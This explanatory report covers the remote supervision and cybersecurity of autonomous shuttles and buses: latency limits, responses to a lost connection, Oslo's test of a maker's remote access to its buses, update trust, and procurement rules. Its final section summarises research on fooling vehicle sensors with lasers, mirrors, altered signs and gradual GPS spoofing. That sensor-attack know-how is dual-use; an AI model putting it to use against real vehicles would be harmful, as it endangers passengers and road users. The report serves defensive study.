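If the delay exceeds 0.2 seconds, the driver must slow down until the vehicle travels no further during the longer delay than it would have in 0.2 seconds at its original speed. With a delay of 0.38 seconds, the permitted speed falls from 20 km/h to about 10.5 km/h:

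20 km/h × 0.2 ÷ 0.38 ≈ 10.5 km/h

If the delay is still too long when the vehicle reaches the lower speed, the system calculates a new limit from that speed. The next limits would be about 5.5 and 2.9 km/h. A brief network slowdown therefore only slows the van, but a lasting one brings it almost to a halt. This is sensible on a quiet street, though a van moving that slowly on a fast road would create a different danger.

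### Why the average is not enough

Suppose one connection always has a delay of 150 milliseconds. On another, nine messages in ten take 100 milliseconds and the tenth takes 600. Both average 150 milliseconds, but at 20 km/h the van travels 0.8 metres during a 150-millisecond delay and 3.3 metres during a 600-millisecond one.

A driver can partly adapt to a steady delay by steering and braking a little earlier. When the delay keeps changing, a correction that worked in one bend may come too late in the next. The video may also freeze and then jump. The system could smooth the video by delaying every picture as long as the slowest one, but the driver would then always see the road as it was 600 milliseconds ago.

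The evidence is mixed on whether variation in delay makes remote driving worse. *Feasibility Assessment of Remote Driving via Latency Analysis* (2026) cites work by Liu and colleagues showing that it can on 4G networks. Neumeier and colleagues (2019) tested 28 people in a driving simulator and found that driving deteriorated at a delay of about 300 milliseconds, but that varying the delay did not consistently make it worse. This suggests that people cope with some variation. A single long delay just as a pedestrian steps out would still be dangerous, and may happen too rarely to appear in a short experiment.

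Too much delay can also make steering unstable. When a van drifts to the left, the driver steers right, but the screen still shows the van too far to the left, so the driver steers further right than necessary. The next correction may overshoot in the other direction. *Nonlinear Performance Degradation of Vision-Based Teleoperation under Network Latency* (2026) examined this effect in 180 simulated runs in which a program used delayed pictures to steer a vehicle along its lane. Control became unstable when the pictures were between 150 and 225 milliseconds late, and at shorter delays if the commands were also late. The change was abrupt, so a system that works well at 140 milliseconds may have little margin left.

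These figures do not translate directly into a limit for human drivers. People can anticipate a bend in a way that this program could not, but they also react more slowly and get tired. The simulation had no traffic, lost data or variation in delay. It supports keeping the delay well below the point at which driving visibly deteriorates. The German limit of 0.2 seconds for both directions together appears to do this when compared with Neumeier's 300 milliseconds.

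### Different limits for driving and assistance

Senator Markey's questions to the seven American companies also covered their average and worst delays. The Office of Senator Edward J. Markey published these one-way figures:

| Company | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100 to 140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, staff in the US | 150 ms | Not stated |
| Waymo, staff overseas | 250 ms | Not stated |
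| Nuro | 200 ms | Not stated |
| Motional | 300 ms to the assistant, 80 ms back | Not stated |
| Zoox | Not stated | 333 ms |
| Aurora | None given | None given |
| Tesla | None given | None given |

The companies may not have measured the same delay, since a figure for the network alone would leave out the camera, encoder and screen. The lack of a figure from Tesla matters most, because its staff can drive cars remotely. At their limit of 10 miles per hour (16 km/h), a car travels another 0.45 metres for every tenth of a second of delay.

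Markey's office cites the study by Neumeier and colleagues for its statement that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. The office acknowledges that no research or federal standard has identified a dangerous delay for remote assistance, but it still presents the range of figures as a serious risk. This is harder to justify for companies whose staff only answer questions.

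Suppose a shuttle has stopped behind a parked van and requests permission to pass. The remote assistant takes 10 seconds to study the picture and answer. An extra 300 milliseconds of connection delay makes the answer only 3 percent later, and the shuttle is stationary while it waits. But a cyclist at 20 km/h covers 56 metres in those 10 seconds, so even with a perfect connection, the shuttle's software has to check the oncoming lane again before the shuttle pulls out.

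A limit of 0.2 seconds for both remote driving and remote assistance would exclude Motional's assistants and Waymo's overseas staff without preventing many wrong answers. A common limit of 0.5 seconds would suit assistance better, but a remotely driven van at 50 km/h could travel 7 metres in that time, plus the distance covered while the driver reacts. It would make more sense to set the limit for driving according to speed, as Germany does, and to give each assistant's answer an expiry time, counted from when the camera took the picture. The software would request a new answer if the first arrived too late or the scene had changed.

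### When the connection fails

A remotely driven van has to detect for itself when the connection to its driver fails. One common method is for the control centre to send a short message at regular intervals, perhaps 20 times a second. If six in a row fail to arrive, the van could treat the connection as lost after 0.3 seconds, by which time it has travelled 1.7 metres at 20 km/h. A shorter wait would cause needless stops during brief network delays, while a longer one would let the van travel further without a driver.

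A delay of three to five seconds, as UST reported for EasyMile's shuttle in 2020, can work when the shuttle's own software is driving. But a van that depends on a remote driver would travel 17 to 28 metres in that time. If it kept going straight as the road entered a curve with a 30-metre radius, it would be half a metre off course after one second and more than 4 metres off after three.

Once the van detects that it has lost its connection, it has to slow down without surprising the drivers behind it. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier simulations by some of the same researchers, in which a remotely driven vehicle lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line while another vehicle followed. The researchers varied the braking and the following driver's reaction time,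 and concluded that this response was unsafe because a rear-end collision was highly likely even when the vehicle braked no harder than a human driver would.

The German regulation requires the van to reach a minimal risk condition on its own by stopping at the safest possible place, with its hazard lights on and without endangering other road users. Remote driving may resume only after someone has found and removed the cause of the stop, though a person in the vehicle can take over and drive it away. The regulation allows the stopping system to be less capable than a full automated driving system. This keeps the equipment affordable, but it is hard to see how a simple system could always choose a safe place, particularly if it can do little more than brake in its lane.

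### The next stop or an immediate halt

Driving on to the next planned stop, as EasyMile does, is the better response if the shuttle's software is working normally and the rest of the route is within its operational design domain. Passengers can get off at a familiar place, and the shuttle does not block a junction or surprise the driver behind.

It also means the shuttle travels unsupervised for longer. If the five stops on the Düsseldorf route were evenly spaced, they would be a little over 600 metres apart, and a shuttle at 20 km/h would need almost two minutes to travel between them. During that time, nobody in the control room could see a passenger who had fallen or answer a call for help.

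An immediate stop is safer if a remote driver was in control and the shuttle cannot drive itself, if the shuttle has lost a sensor as well as its connection, or if passengers press the emergency button. The choice is less clear if the shuttle loses contact halfway past a parked van, on the wrong side of the road. Stopping there could cause a head-on collision, so the shuttle should finish passing the van if its sensors show that the way is clear, and otherwise stop and warn other traffic.

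A shuttle therefore needs more than one response to a lost connection. The operator could mark several safe stopping places between the regular stops and have the shuttle drive to the nearest one, if its software can handle the road there. The shuttle could still stop at once if something else went wrong. Attackers might cut the connection, which is another reason to choose places where passengers can wait safely.

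### Limiting where people may drive remotely

Brettin and colleagues use a construction site to show the problem with relying on remote driving to get a vehicle through places its software cannot handle, a use companies often promote. The software detects that the site is outside its operational design domain and requests a remote driver. If the connection fails halfway through, the driver can no longer control the vehicle, and the only backup is the software that could not handle the site.

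Some of the American companies' answers to Markey raise the same question. These companies said their vehicles are often designed to pull off the road if they cannot reach an assistant in time. Markey's office pointed out that this assumes the vehicle can pull off the road without help.

Brettin and colleagues propose allowing remote driving only where the vehicle could still stop safely without a connection. They list the vehicle's possible states, such as software driving within its limits or a person driving remotely, and examine what would happen in each state after a fault or a lost connection. They include a state in the permitted domain if the vehicle can always reach an adequate minimal risk condition, and exclude it if nobody can say what the vehicle would do.

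The permitted domain can be larger than the one in which the software drives by itself. In one example, the automated driving system can handle a motorway in dry weather but not in rain. A separate system, built only to stop the vehicle safely, also works in rain, so a person may drive remotely then. Neither system can handle snow, so the vehicle has to stop when snow begins, and an authority might refuse to let it run in winter.

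The same test would be useful on a shuttle route. Before allowing remote driving through a construction site, the operator would check whether the shuttle could detect the workers and barriers and stop without hitting them or blocking the only lane. If it could not, someone would have to drive it through from inside, even with a good mobile signal.

The proposal is conceptual, and Brettin and colleagues did not test it on a vehicle or explain how to measure whether a stop would be safe enough. They acknowledge that the stopping system would in effect be a Level 4 system, because no human is available as a backup. It would be simpler than software that has to complete the whole trip, but developers would still have to solve some of the difficult problems they hoped to avoid by using a remote driver. One of the researchers, Ole Hans, works for Vay, which operates remotely driven vehicles, but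 the argument hardly favours such companies, since it restricts where they could drive.

Brettin and colleagues also argue that their approach removes the need to prove in advance that the connection is reliable, because no operator can guarantee a mobile network. This is right for a single failure, but the number of failures still matters because even a well-planned stop carries some risk of a rear-end collision or a fall on board. If the connection fails on 1 trip in 100, a service with 50 trips a day will make an emergency stop every other day on average. Good coverage would reduce that number, but the shuttle would still need to be able to stop when the connection fails.

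Under the German regulation, the application must include a map of network coverage, and the authority must examine places where the signal may be poor, such as tunnels and narrow streets between tall buildings. The authority must also check on the route, under real conditions, that the vehicle can reach a minimal risk condition. In Düsseldorf, the safety operators could brake if the connection failed. To run the vans without them, MIRA would have to show that the vehicles could stop safely on their own anywhere on the 2.5 kilometres, including in traffic and bad weather. Navya avoided this problem in Las Vegas by keeping an attendant on board the shuttle. Its staff in Lyon could have driven the shuttle remotely but never did because of the delay.

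## Oslo's test of who can reach a bus through its mobile connection

The mobile link that carries a remote driver's commands can also give the manufacturer access to a vehicle long after selling it. In 2025 Ruter, the public transport authority for Oslo and Akershus, tested how far such access went on two electric buses. Fortune's *Tests showing Chinese-made buses can be stopped remotely prompt Norwegian pullback* (2025) makes clear that these were ordinary buses with drivers and that nobody could operate them remotely.

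The result matters for autonomous shuttles because their connections give more access to the driving controls. If a bus loses power, its driver can normally still steer to the kerb and brake. On a shuttle, software does the steering and braking, and an update can change that software.

### Two buses inside a mountain

Ruter chose a brand-new bus from the Chinese company Yutong and a three-year-old one from the Dutch maker VDL. The testers took both into a disused mine, where the rock shut out external signals. They wanted to know whether anyone could use the buses for surveillance, and whether anyone could influence them from outside. Ruter's *We have conducted a comprehensive safety test of electric buses* gives the main findings:

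- The cameras had no internet connection, so they could not send pictures out.
- The VDL bus could not receive software updates over the mobile network.
- The Yutong bus could. Its maker had direct digital access to each bus for updates and diagnostics, through a Romanian SIM card.
- That connection reached the control system for the battery and power supply, so Yutong could in theory stop the bus or make it unusable.
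- A Chinese update platform with Yutong on its customer list had security flaws. The testers reported them to the provider, and they have since been repaired.

The finding about the cameras covers only part of the surveillance question. Breivik and Tjomsland (2026) write in *ITS Norway mener* that connected vehicles typically report their position and the state of their systems, and that some could also collect sound or details of nearby Wi-Fi networks. Tjomsland worked on the test project, and Breivik represents a Norwegian association for transport technology.

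EconoTimes' *Yutong Overseas Bus Sales Rise 22.49% as Buyers Review Security* notes that Ruter reported no actual shutdown and that there is no evidence Yutong ever misused its access. According to the Danish transport company Movia, advisers from the University of South-Eastern Norway told a conference that neither a hacker nor the supplier could take control of the bus. This is consistent with Ruter's finding if "control" means driving the bus, since cutting its power requires much less access.

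### How an over-the-air update works

Over-the-air updates let a manufacturer repair faults quickly without calling vehicles into a workshop. Systems differ in detail, but a well-designed one goes through these steps:

| Step | What happens | How trust can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Signing | The maker calculates a hash of the new software and signs it with a secret key | A thief with the key, or a dishonest employee, can sign harmful software |
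| Delivery | A server sends the file over an encrypted connection while the vehicle keeps running the old version | An intruder in the server can choose which vehicles receive what, and a jammer can keep a repair from arriving |
| Verification | The vehicle checks the signature with the maker's public key, and checks that the file is meant for this model and newer than its present software | A badly designed vehicle skips a check, or lets an intruder replace the public key |
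| Installation | The vehicle, parked and with enough charge, writes the new version to a spare part of its memory and restarts | The update starts during a trip, or some of the vehicle's computers update and others do not |
| Return to the old version | If the new software fails its self-tests, the vehicle restarts with the previous version | The old version still has the flaw, or the new one passes its tests and fails later |

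A valid signature shows who approved the software, but not whether it is safe. Suppose a shuttle maker wants fewer needless stops and changes the software so that the shuttle brakes only when two sensors agree. Even if the update is genuine, arrives intact and installs correctly, the shuttle may then hit an obstacle that only one sensor has recognised, as the cart in Eiheiji did. The self-tests would not catch this, because every program is running as designed.

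Operators want the option of returning to an older software version for recovery, but an attacker could use it to bring back a flaw that the maker had already repaired. A vehicle can keep the previous version for emergencies and refuse anything older, though for a while a failed update could still restore the flaw.

Remote diagnostics need their own protection because the checks on software updates do not cover them. During a diagnostic session, a technician reads fault codes from a distance and may be able to send commands, such as an instruction to disconnect a battery, without installing new software. Ruter found that Yutong had access for both updates and diagnostics but did not specify which could be used to stop the bus. An operator would need to know, because blocking updates would not block a diagnostic command.

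### The maker's access and an intruder's

Yutong's connection was a normal feature of the product, and other manufacturers have similar access to their vehicles. According to Okdiario's *Norway tested a Chinese-built bus inside a mountain*, General Motors can block a stolen vehicle from restarting or slow it to idling speed, and lets fleet managers disable their own vehicles remotely. Whether such access is legitimate depends on who uses it, for what purpose and with whose permission.

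An intruder may try to take over the same access. CleanTechnica (2025) argues that where a manufacturer keeps control of live systems, a compromised account or server could interrupt service or even safety functions. The flaws in the update platform show that this kind of attack deserves attention. A platform with several customers is also an attractive target, because one break-in might give access to vehicles from more than one maker.

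Signatures, strong passwords and network separation can keep such intruders out, but they give almost no protection against misuse by the manufacturer, which holds the signing key and the passwords. To guard against that, the vehicle's operator needs some control of its own over what is sent to the vehicle.

CleanTechnica calls these weaknesses problems of engineering and governance, "not nationality". That is right about stolen accounts and poor encryption, but less convincing about a manufacturer under pressure from its government. In *Forslag til endring i forskrift om utslippskrav til kjøretøy ved offentlig anskaffelse* (2026), Norway's transport ministry (Samferdselsdepartementet) cites the National Security Authority's view that hostile activity is easier to arrange where nearly the whole supply chain lies in a country with which Norway has no security cooperation. The ministry also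 considers it unlikely that Chinese actors would launch direct cyberattacks on their own country's vehicle brands.

### Yutong's reply and the choice of buses

Yutong said that remote control of its buses is technically impossible. It said that over-the-air updates need the operator's explicit approval and affect only comfort, interface and diagnostic functions, according to Sustainable Bus' *Yutong responds to cybersecurity allegations*. Nahverkehrspraxis' *Norway stages European ‘Cyberbus-Gate’* reports the company's further statement that no external signal can affect the accelerator, steering or brakes. Yutong also said that its update system is certified under the United Nations rule on software updates and that it stores European vehicle data in Frankfurt.

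Much of this reply answers a claim that Ruter did not make, since both sides agree that nobody can drive the bus remotely. They disagree about whether the connection can affect the battery and power supply, which matters because a bus without power stops even if only the driver can control its brakes and steering.

The promise to ask for approval is useful, but its value depends on how Yutong enforces it. If the bus installs any file with the maker's signature, approval is only a business procedure that the maker or an intruder could ignore. If the bus also required the operator's signature, an intruder would have to break into both organisations.

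The German trade magazine Nahverkehrspraxis objected that the two buses were not comparable. Ruter had compared a new, connected Yutong with an older VDL that did not receive online updates, and had dismissed the VDL as "not that interesting". The magazine asked why Ruter had not used a modern bus from a large European maker. Sustainable Bus' *Ruter identifies cybersecurity risks in connected electric buses during tests* reports that at least one such bus, the Mercedes eIntouro, also receives over-the-air updates.

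The objection is sound if the test is used to compare Chinese and European buses, because the difference between the two buses may come entirely from their age and equipment. It does not weaken the finding about Yutong's own access, which does not depend on the second bus. Accounts also conflict on whether Yutong had a chance to respond before publication. Nahverkehrspraxis writes that Ruter did not involve the company before, during or after the test, while Okdiario reports that Yutong received the findings before they were published.

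### Cutting the connection

Ruter considered the Yutong bus easy to isolate because it had only one route between the outside world and its critical functions, and its systems were not closely linked. Bus-News' *Norway Ruter examines cybersecurity risks in Chinese electric buses* describes the method as removing the SIM card, and Yutong said that a bus runs normally without it.

Breivik and Tjomsland dispute that the test established this. They write that nobody demonstrated removing the SIM card, and that the testers only suggested disconnecting the whole communication module. Wi-Fi, Bluetooth and satellite signals do not need the card, and a manufacturer could build an electronic SIM into a chip where the operator might never find it. Their account of what the testers did is the more reliable one because Tjomsland belonged to the project. New Norwegian tests of the question were due in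 autumn 2026.

Cutting a bus's mobile connection makes maintenance harder, even if it blocks remote access. Some companies in Finland that own Yutong buses have already done it. Johanna Wallin, transport director at Helsinki's regional authority, said this disables remote diagnostics and may affect repairs under warranty, according to MTV Uutiset's *Suomeen on ostettu Kiinasta paljon sähköbusseja, joissa on "tappokytkin"*. Without remote diagnostics, a mechanic has to go to the bus to read a fault code.

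Removing the SIM card would affect a shuttle without an attendant much more, because its remote supervisor also relies on the mobile connection. The manufacturer would be shut out, but the operator would also have to end the service. Such a shuttle therefore needs separate connections for its supervisor and its manufacturer, so that the operator can cut off the manufacturer without losing supervision. The operator might open the manufacturer's connection only at the depot, with the vehicle parked and a technician present. EasyMile followed a similar principle in 2020, when it loaded updates on site.

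### Holding back and inspecting updates

Ruter also plans to delay signals on their way to the bus so that its staff can examine an update before the bus receives it. But Breivik and Tjomsland point out that the manufacturer controls the update process, encrypts it and protects it as intellectual property. Without a key, Ruter could see when a file arrives and how large it is, but not what it changes. It would need a readable copy from the manufacturer, and even then a hidden function is hard to find in a large program.

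Another option is to test the update on a few buses first. According to Tu.no's *Frp krever Kina-stopp for nye busser i Oslo*, 305 of Ruter's 1,401 buses come from China. If all of them installed the same bad update overnight, Ruter could lose 22 percent of its fleet. Running the update on ten buses for a week first would put less than 1 percent of the fleet at risk.

The other 295 buses would meanwhile go without the update, for a total of 295 × 7 = 2,065 bus-days. This delay matters little for a new dashboard display. It could matter a lot for a serious security flaw, because attackers can compare the old and new software to find out what the maker has repaired, then look for vehicles still running the old version. A shorter trial, perhaps a day, would make sense for urgent repairs. The operator should have a say in which repairs are urgent, because the manufacturer could otherwise label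 updates urgent to avoid the longer wait.

A trial cannot expose everything. The National Security Authority warns that someone could place a hidden back door in a digital component and use it much later. Software that works normally until a certain date would pass a week-long trial.

### Firewalls and contracts

Ruter is developing a local firewall that would address such delayed commands in another way. This type of firewall sits between the mobile modem and the vehicle's internal network and lets through only messages the operator has allowed. For instance, it could let the bus send out its battery temperature but block an incoming command to switch the battery off. To write these rules, the operator must know what each message means, which probably requires the manufacturer's help. The operator must also revise the rules whenever an update changes the messages, and the firewall needs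 its own security updates.

On a shuttle, the firewall would have to let through a supervisor's permission to pass a parked van but block a command from the maker's server. It can do this reliably only if each message carries a signature showing who sent it. Ruter wants to act before the next generation of buses becomes more integrated and harder to secure. Its experts compared today's buses with a car from 2016 and expect the risk to grow as vehicles gain driver assistance and autonomy, which shuttles already have.

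Ruter's stricter purchasing terms may be the most useful of its measures for shuttle operators, who have the most influence over a manufacturer before they sign a contract. Without suitable terms, an operator may have no right to see or refuse an update. A contract could list every remote function, require the operator's approval for each update, and provide a way to keep the shuttle running safely if the manufacturer withdraws its service. These terms would add work for bidders, and some small manufacturers might not bid.

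### Denmark reviews the paperwork

Movia, which runs bus services in the Copenhagen region, commissioned the consultancy EY to assess the electric buses on its routes. EY looked at Chinese makers, including Yutong and BYD, and European ones, including Volvo, Mercedes-Benz and VDL. It found risks but judged them manageable, and it found no evidence that Asian makers generally had lower standards, according to Bussmagasinet's *Elbussar cybersäkra men risker finns* (2026).

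EY recommended putting its findings into current as well as future contracts. Movia intends to require:

- documented security work by the bus companies' suppliers
- more openness about remote access and software updates
- rapid reporting of security incidents
- set procedures for tightening security when the threat rises
- a way to limit or disconnect functions, for instance by removing the SIM card.

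These are sensible terms, but EY relied on questionnaires and documents and did not test any bus. EconoTimes reports that Yutong's documents fully matched the criteria for software updates. This is evidence of good procedures, but it does not show what the connection can reach, which was Ruter's question. The last term on Movia's list also depends on the method that Breivik and Tjomsland consider unproven. A bus company that accepts this method should try it on a bus in service and check for any other remaining connections.

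Changing suppliers would cost Movia more than changing contracts. In August 2025, Movia estimated that choosing European-made electric buses in future tenders would cost an extra 13 to 26 million Danish kroner a year, because of higher prices and running costs, weaker battery warranties and late deliveries.

### Norway looks at dependence

Norway's government has focused on the share of buses that come from any one country. In August 2026 its transport ministry, Samferdselsdepartementet, proposed guidance for the county authorities that buy most bus services. Under the guidance, the authorities would obtain a substantial share of their buses from countries with which Norway has security cooperation, and avoid relying on one or a few manufacturers. The roads authority estimates that without such measures, about 60 percent of Norwegian buses will come from countries without that cooperation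 by 2033.

Buying from several makers reduces the damage from a single attack or a halt in deliveries. It does not make any individual bus safer, and the operator has to learn and monitor more update systems. A town with three shuttles would find the advice hard to follow, because three models would need three sets of spare parts and three kinds of training.

The ministry also proposed an exception, where security requires it, to the rule that new city buses must produce no emissions. It acknowledged that modern buses in general have these weaknesses, whether electric or not, so buying a Chinese diesel bus would not solve the problem. The exception would only give buyers more choice among manufacturers in other countries. The consultation closed on 19 November. As of that month, Norway had not banned Chinese buses, although Stortinget's *Innst. 186 S (2025–2026)* records a proposal by members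 of parliament to stop buying them.

In May 2026 the ministry asked the roads authority to examine whether buses can run without a network connection over time, and to carry out physical tests if useful. These engineering answers will take longer, with results due by 1 February 2027 according to Samferdselsdepartementet's *Supplerende tildelingsbrev nr. 10 oppdrag nr.18* (2026). They could help shuttle operators more than the purchasing advice, particularly if the authority records which functions fail after a bus has been offline for days or weeks.

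Other buyers have continued to order from Yutong. Zurich expects its first buses from the company in mid-2027. The city's transport operator points to UN cyber security approval and to tests by ethical hackers, according to Watson's *Sicherheitsbedenken bei den China-Bussen?*. Singapore ordered 100 buses from a Yutong consortium. Its transport ministry said in January 2026 that independent technical assessments were under way and that manufacturers had assured it that the existing electric buses could not receive remote commands.

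### The American rule on Chinese and Russian technology

The United States has gone further than these countries by restricting technology according to its origin. Its Connected Vehicle Rule, in effect since March 2025, applies mainly to technology linked to China or Russia. From the 2027 model year, it bans the import and sale of connected vehicles containing certain software subject to those governments' control. According to Power Progress' *Off-highway machines could fall foul of Connected Vehicle Rule* (2026), the ban covers systems that connect the vehicle to the outside world and software for automated driving. Restrictions on connectivity hardware follow by 2029.

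As an exception, older software may stay in use if a Chinese owner transferred it to a non-Chinese one before 17 March 2026, according to Jacobs's *US bans Chinese software from connected cars, triggering a major industry overhaul*. The deadline set off a wave of company restructuring. The exception spares manufacturers from rewriting working programs, but a change of owner does not remove a flaw or a hidden function. Manufacturers also have trouble proving where their software came from, because suppliers are reluctant to show them the source code.

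The rule covers vehicles weighing up to 10,000 pounds (about 4.5 tonnes) fully loaded, which includes many small shuttles but not full-size city buses. The News' *US set to block Chinese software from smart and connected cars* reports that the responsible agency has indicated that similar limits may follow for commercial vehicles. Manufacturers can apply for permission to keep selling an affected model. AsiaOne's *US connected-car rule prompts Ford, other automakers to seek licenses* (2026) reported in June that Ford had applied for permission to keep selling its China-built Lincoln Nautilus.

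Congress was considering further restrictions in the summer of 2026. *US connected-car crackdown widens from Chinese tech to ownership ties* (Yu, 2026) describes proposed ownership thresholds that could affect carmakers based outside China. According to Mondaq's *Connected Vehicles Face Growing National Security Scrutiny Under Defense Bill*, a Senate defence bill would bar vehicles already prohibited under the rule from military sites after 1 July 2027, and a wider group of vehicles with links to foreign adversaries from 2029. A shuttle operator that serves a military base would have to check its suppliers again before 2029.

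Restrictions on origin reduce the chance that a hostile government could order a manufacturer to disable vehicles, but they do not limit the remote access of manufacturers that remain on the market or stop an intruder from stealing one of their accounts. An American shuttle operator would still need the right to approve updates and a way to disconnect the manufacturer without losing its own connection.

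## Experiments that deceive a vehicle's sensors

A vehicle's sensors have to accept light and radio waves from their surroundings, and a firewall like the one Ruter is developing cannot filter these. Anyone who can imitate the light that returns to a lidar, or the satellite signals that a receiver times to work out its position, can feed the driving software false data without breaking into a computer.

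Nobody appears to have published a physical test that deceived the sensors of a moving passenger shuttle. *Combined Safety and Cybersecurity Testing Methodology* (2022) tested Tallinn University of Technology's iseAuto shuttle in simulation, and researchers in Geneva tested a real shuttle only while it was parked. The closest evidence comes from tests on other vehicles, including two that ran Autoware, open-source driving software that some shuttles use.

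### Lasers that hide a pedestrian or invent a wall

Sato, Suzuki and colleagues presented some of the most realistic lidar tests so far in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, at the 2025 Network and Distributed System Security Symposium. They aimed a laser from the roadside at the lidar of an approaching car up to 110 metres away. The laser was stronger than the lidar's returning light, so its pulses could replace the real echoes. This hid a real object or produced points where there was nothing.

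In the main test, a person drove the car along a flat, straight private road towards a pedestrian standing 2 metres to the side of the lane. The researchers made four runs at each of six speeds, from 10 to 60 km/h. Without the laser, the detection software found the pedestrian in every lidar frame when the car was 10 to 40 metres away. With the laser, it missed the pedestrian in 96 to 100 percent of frames from 20 to 70 metres away. A car at 60 km/h needs about 20 metres just to brake, so detecting someone in the lane from less than 20 metres away would probably not have prevented a collision.

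A slow shuttle has a better chance of recovering. At 20 km/h, the laser hid the pedestrian in only 76 percent of frames between 20 and 10 metres. A shuttle takes 1.8 seconds to cover those 10 metres, so a lidar producing ten frames a second would detect the pedestrian in about 4 frames out of 18. With a half-second delay and braking at 2.5 metres per second squared, the shuttle needs about 9 metres to stop, so any of the four detections would come early enough. But a shuttle whose software ignores isolated detections, perhaps to avoid braking for steam, might still drive on.

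Some newer lidars add a pattern to their pulses and reject light that lacks it. Sato and colleagues overcame this protection on one lidar model, and beyond 50 metres the software missed the pedestrian in every frame. The attack had no visible effect between 20 and 30 metres, where the software missed the pedestrian in 40 to 50 percent of frames during the attack and in about half without it.

The researchers also attacked a small vehicle that Autoware was driving. It normally stopped 7 metres short of an inflatable mock car, but under attack, travelling at up to 5 km/h, it drove into the mock car. In a separate test at 15 km/h, it stopped for a wall that did not exist and stayed there for as long as the attack lasted. These tests show that false echoes can affect driving, but the researchers do not say how many runs they made. The false wall also depended on the predictable scanning pattern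 of the vehicle's older lidar. Newer models with random timing prevent that kind of attack.

Electromagnetic interference, like a laser, may be able to deceive a lidar sensor. Security Boulevard's *NDSS 2025* (2025) summarises research from Zhejiang University in which such interference added or removed lidar points, or switched the sensor off, in tests on five commercial models.

### Mirrors and altered signs

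Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025), in *Seeing is Deceiving*, used mirrors costing about $60, and no electronics, to redirect the lidar's own pulses. A pulse that bounces off a mirror and then hits another surface takes longer to return, so the lidar records a point behind the mirror, where there may be nothing. A mirror can also direct pulses away from a real object and towards the road, so the lidar records clear ground.

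The researchers tested whether mirrors could hide a real object from a car's lidar or create a false one, using a Kia Soul in a closed car park in dry weather. To hide an object, they kept the car stationary and placed a mirror in front of a traffic cone 4 metres away. They made two ten-second recordings in each of four arrangements, and the cone was missing from the lidar data in all eight. To create an object, they had Autoware drive the car at 8 km/h towards a turn. In every successful attack, the car stopped for an obstacle that was not there. With enough mirrors, the software labelled the false object a car with 74 percent confidence. The researchers do not say how many times they tried to create an object, so the success rate is unknown.

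The mirror in the cone test was itself an obstacle, and a camera could have detected it, so the test is less alarming than it sounds. The false car is a more practical threat to a shuttle because the mirror can stand beside the road. In a simulation, a car travelling at over 25 km/h stopped so suddenly that the vehicle behind crashed into it.

Cameras can be tricked in similar ways. UST describes how security researchers altered a 35 mph speed limit sign so that two Teslas read it as 85 mph and began to accelerate before their drivers braked. A shuttle that takes its speed limits from a stored map would not respond to such a sign, and its own top speed would protect it further. Temporary signs at roadworks are harder to deal with because they are not on the map.

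An altered sign that deceives one vehicle may not deceive another. In a study of commercial sign-reading systems summarised by daily.dev, some attacks worked every time on one system but not reliably on others. One reason is that these systems store signs they have already read, so an attacker would presumably have to keep a sign hidden during the vehicle's whole approach.

### How a mapped route exposes and protects a shuttle

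A false position can be worse than a false obstacle, because it can lead the shuttle off its permitted line while the software detects nothing wrong. In an older experiment, *Legal Over-the-Air GPS Spoofing*, engineers from the Southwest Research Institute shifted an automated vehicle's calculated position by up to about 10 metres at a time, and the vehicle immediately steered to compensate. Their equipment used an antenna on the vehicle, which an outsider would find hard to install.

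The Geneva tests were closer to what a stranger could do. *Symbiotic Analysis of Security Assessment and Penetration Tests* (Benyahya, Bergerat and colleagues, 2023) describes six tests in which researchers transmitted false satellite signals to a parked 15-passenger shuttle. The signals fooled a phone and a tablet nearby but had no visible effect on the shuttle. The researchers could not read the shuttle's logs, so they could not tell whether the signal was too weak, came from the wrong direction for the roof antenna, or was blocked by some protection. The result is only weak evidence that the shuttle was secure, and does not show how it would have behaved while driving.

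Map matching with lidar is also vulnerable. *SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2025) names autonomous buses as a target because these vehicles follow a fixed route. An attacker can record the surroundings in advance and look for the stretch where a false signal would do the most harm.

Nagata and colleagues deceived the lidar of a small ground vehicle from up to 50 metres away and tested three positioning programs. Removing lidar points caused position errors of 4.2 to 8.4 metres, and adding false points caused errors of 2.8 to 4.8 metres. On a local road, a deviation of only 0.29 metres can bring a vehicle to the lane line. But the programs used lidar alone, whereas a typical shuttle also has wheel sensors, an inertial unit and satellite positioning. The researchers do not report the vehicle's speed or the number of physical runs.

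Location mattered a great deal in the simulations. The one program that used a stored map was wrong by less than half a metre on average at the less exposed places, and by about 2 to 4 metres at the most exposed ones. Buildings on all sides help because an attacker can alter only part of the scan, and the rest still matches the map. On open ground, the few useful features may all lie in one direction.

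A fixed route also helps the operator, who has far fewer places to survey than the operator of a robotaxi that travels all over a city. Staff can use the researchers' method to find the exposed stretches before an attacker does, then add landmarks there or lower the speed. The software can reject any position outside a narrow corridor, and count wheel turns from the last stop to check how far along the route the shuttle should be.

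### A false position that grows slowly

Suppose a shuttle is driving along a straight road at 18 km/h and steers by its satellite position. An attacker feeds it a false position that drifts to the left by 0.1 metres every second. The shuttle steers right in response, so its reported position stays on the permitted line while the shuttle itself moves off the line to the right.

The software compares the satellite position with the position from wheel odometry and the position found by matching lidar data to the map. Odometry errors add up, so the permitted difference from the odometry position starts at 0.2 metres and grows by 1 percent of the distance travelled. The permitted difference from the lidar position stays at 0.3 metres.

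| Time | Satellite position | Wheel odometry | Lidar and map | Permitted difference from the wheels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | On the line | 0.1 m to the right | 0.1 m to the right | 0.25 m |
| 3 s | On the line | 0.3 m to the right | 0.3 m to the right | 0.35 m |
| 5 s | On the line | 0.5 m to the right | 0.5 m to the right | 0.45 m |

The lidar check raises an alarm just after three seconds, and the wheel check follows after four:

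0.1 × t > 0.2 + 0.05 × t, so t > 4 s

If the software compared only the movement within each second, it would find a difference of 0.1 metres every time and never raise an alarm, so it has to add up the evidence. *High-Order Liquid Evidence Encoding for Gradual GNSS Spoofing Detection in Autonomous Driving* (Sabir, Pang and Ashraf, 2026) describes a trained model that does this by tracking how the gap between the satellite and onboard measurements of movement develops. On two of three sets of real driving data, the model scored 0.95 and 0.98 on a scale where 1 means no missed attacks and no false alarms. In one set, it detected both changes from normal driving to an attack within four measurements, though two changes are very few to judge by.

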